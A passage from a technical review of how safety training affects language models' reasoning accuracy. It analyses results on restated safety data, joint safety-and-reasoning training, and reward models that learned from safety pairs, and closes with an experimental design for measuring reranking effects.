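Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training weakens reasoning because it trains a model on text it would not have written itself. One result from Huang and colleagues fits this idea. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, which another R1-distilled model had written.

Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has the answering model restate each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a restatement is too long or comments on the task, a filter rejects it and the original text is used instead. They tested it on DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning in R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step structure. The table shows average reasoning accuracy for s1.1-7B, which scored 57.8 before safety training.

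| Safety data | Original text | Restated text | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 30.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 21.2 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 3.4 |

Average safety stayed above 96% in all three cases. To check the effect of the restated text, the team fixed the total at 600 DirectRefusal examples and raised the share with restated text from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 29.0% is odd because 600 unaltered examples had apparently given 16.4% in the earlier experiment. With a gap that large between similar runs, small differences in these results are not very reliable, but the 37-point rise is much larger than the gap.

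The pattern in the table could also mean that repetition causes much of the harm, regardless of who wrote the text. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT repeat a template, and restating them turns near-identical thoughts into varied ones. STAR-1 was already varied and gained little from being restated.

One result suggests that safety training doesn't have to reduce reasoning accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on restated refusals with QLoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Average safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's. This run also used the lower learning rate. The result doesn't show that restating the text helped preserve reasoning, because the QLoRA run on the original text barely changed the safety scores, so there is no comparable safety gain against which to judge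 its effect on reasoning.

### Mixing in reasoning data

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained on safety and reasoning together. Their method uses reinforcement learning on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and problems in mathematics, code and other subjects. A form of gradient surgery removes conflicts between the safety and reasoning updates. These are the results for the R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model:

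| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| With reasoning data, conflicts left in | 90.60 | 32.53 |
| With reasoning data, conflicts removed | 93.06 | 33.73 |

The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 166 problems. If the test was that size, the model solved 66 problems before safety training, 50 after training without the reasoning data, and 56 after the full method. Mixing and conflict removal together recovered six of the 16 lost problems. Sun and colleagues describe the loss of reasoning ability as effectively eliminated. The five-test averages fit that description, falling by 0.7 points for this model and rising slightly for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but this coding result does not.

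The comparison also lacks a version trained only on the reasoning problems. That training should raise mathematics and code scores, so safety training may have lowered them even if a model trained on both scores the same as it did before.

### Mathematics under a general reward model

A reward model's errors can also reach the answering model through reinforcement learning. In the closest test, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time. They kept the training method fixed and changed the prompts and the source of the reward.

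| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 |

Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat changed the MATH-500 score by one problem, and the team concluded that joint training had no trade-off in mathematics. The change also greatly improved the model's conversation. The answer check was still slightly ahead on AIME and 3.5 to 4.7 points ahead on MBPP.

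The reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, had almost certainly learned from safety pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained it on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. They began their selection with the 80,000-pair set that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Skywork-Reward*. NVIDIA's researchers took safety examples for BR-RM from that set, and a third-party summary, Powerdrill's *Skywork-Reward*, lists the safety dataset WildGuardMix among the set's contents. The share of safety pairs in the 26 million is unclear. The reward model scores 96.7% on the safety section of RewardBench 2 and 77.6% on the mathematics section.

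A reward model with safety training can therefore guide an answering model to nearly the same mathematics score as an answer check. This is encouraging for joint training, but it is a weak test of how well the reward model judges mathematics. Training on chat prompts alone raised the MATH-500 score just as much, so most of the gain can't depend on the reward model distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Yin and colleagues also didn't use a version of the reward model trained without safety pairs, and they gave the answering models no safety training.

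### What carries over to reward models

None of the safety-tax studies tested how a reward model ranks solutions, so the size of the tax can't be used to estimate the size of a reranking loss. Most of the answering models in these studies were also trained only on safety examples in their last stage, while Eurus-RM-7B was trained on a small number of safety pairs mixed in with its other data.

The damage from short refusals could occur in a generative reward model, but it has no direct counterpart in a scalar one, which has no chain of thought to shorten. Su and colleagues' safety critiques were much shorter than their mathematics critiques. If training on short safety critiques makes a judge reason less about mathematics, its mathematics critiques should get shorter after safety training. Using longer safety critiques, or ones the judge has restated in its own words, should then reduce the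 damage.

A developer who reranks answers from a safety-trained model can measure both effects in one experiment with two answering models, one with safety training and one without, and two reward models that differ in the same way. Each reward model ranks the candidates from each answering model. The change in pass@N between the answering models measures the safety tax on the pool of candidates, and the difference between the reward models on the same candidates measures the effect on ranking.
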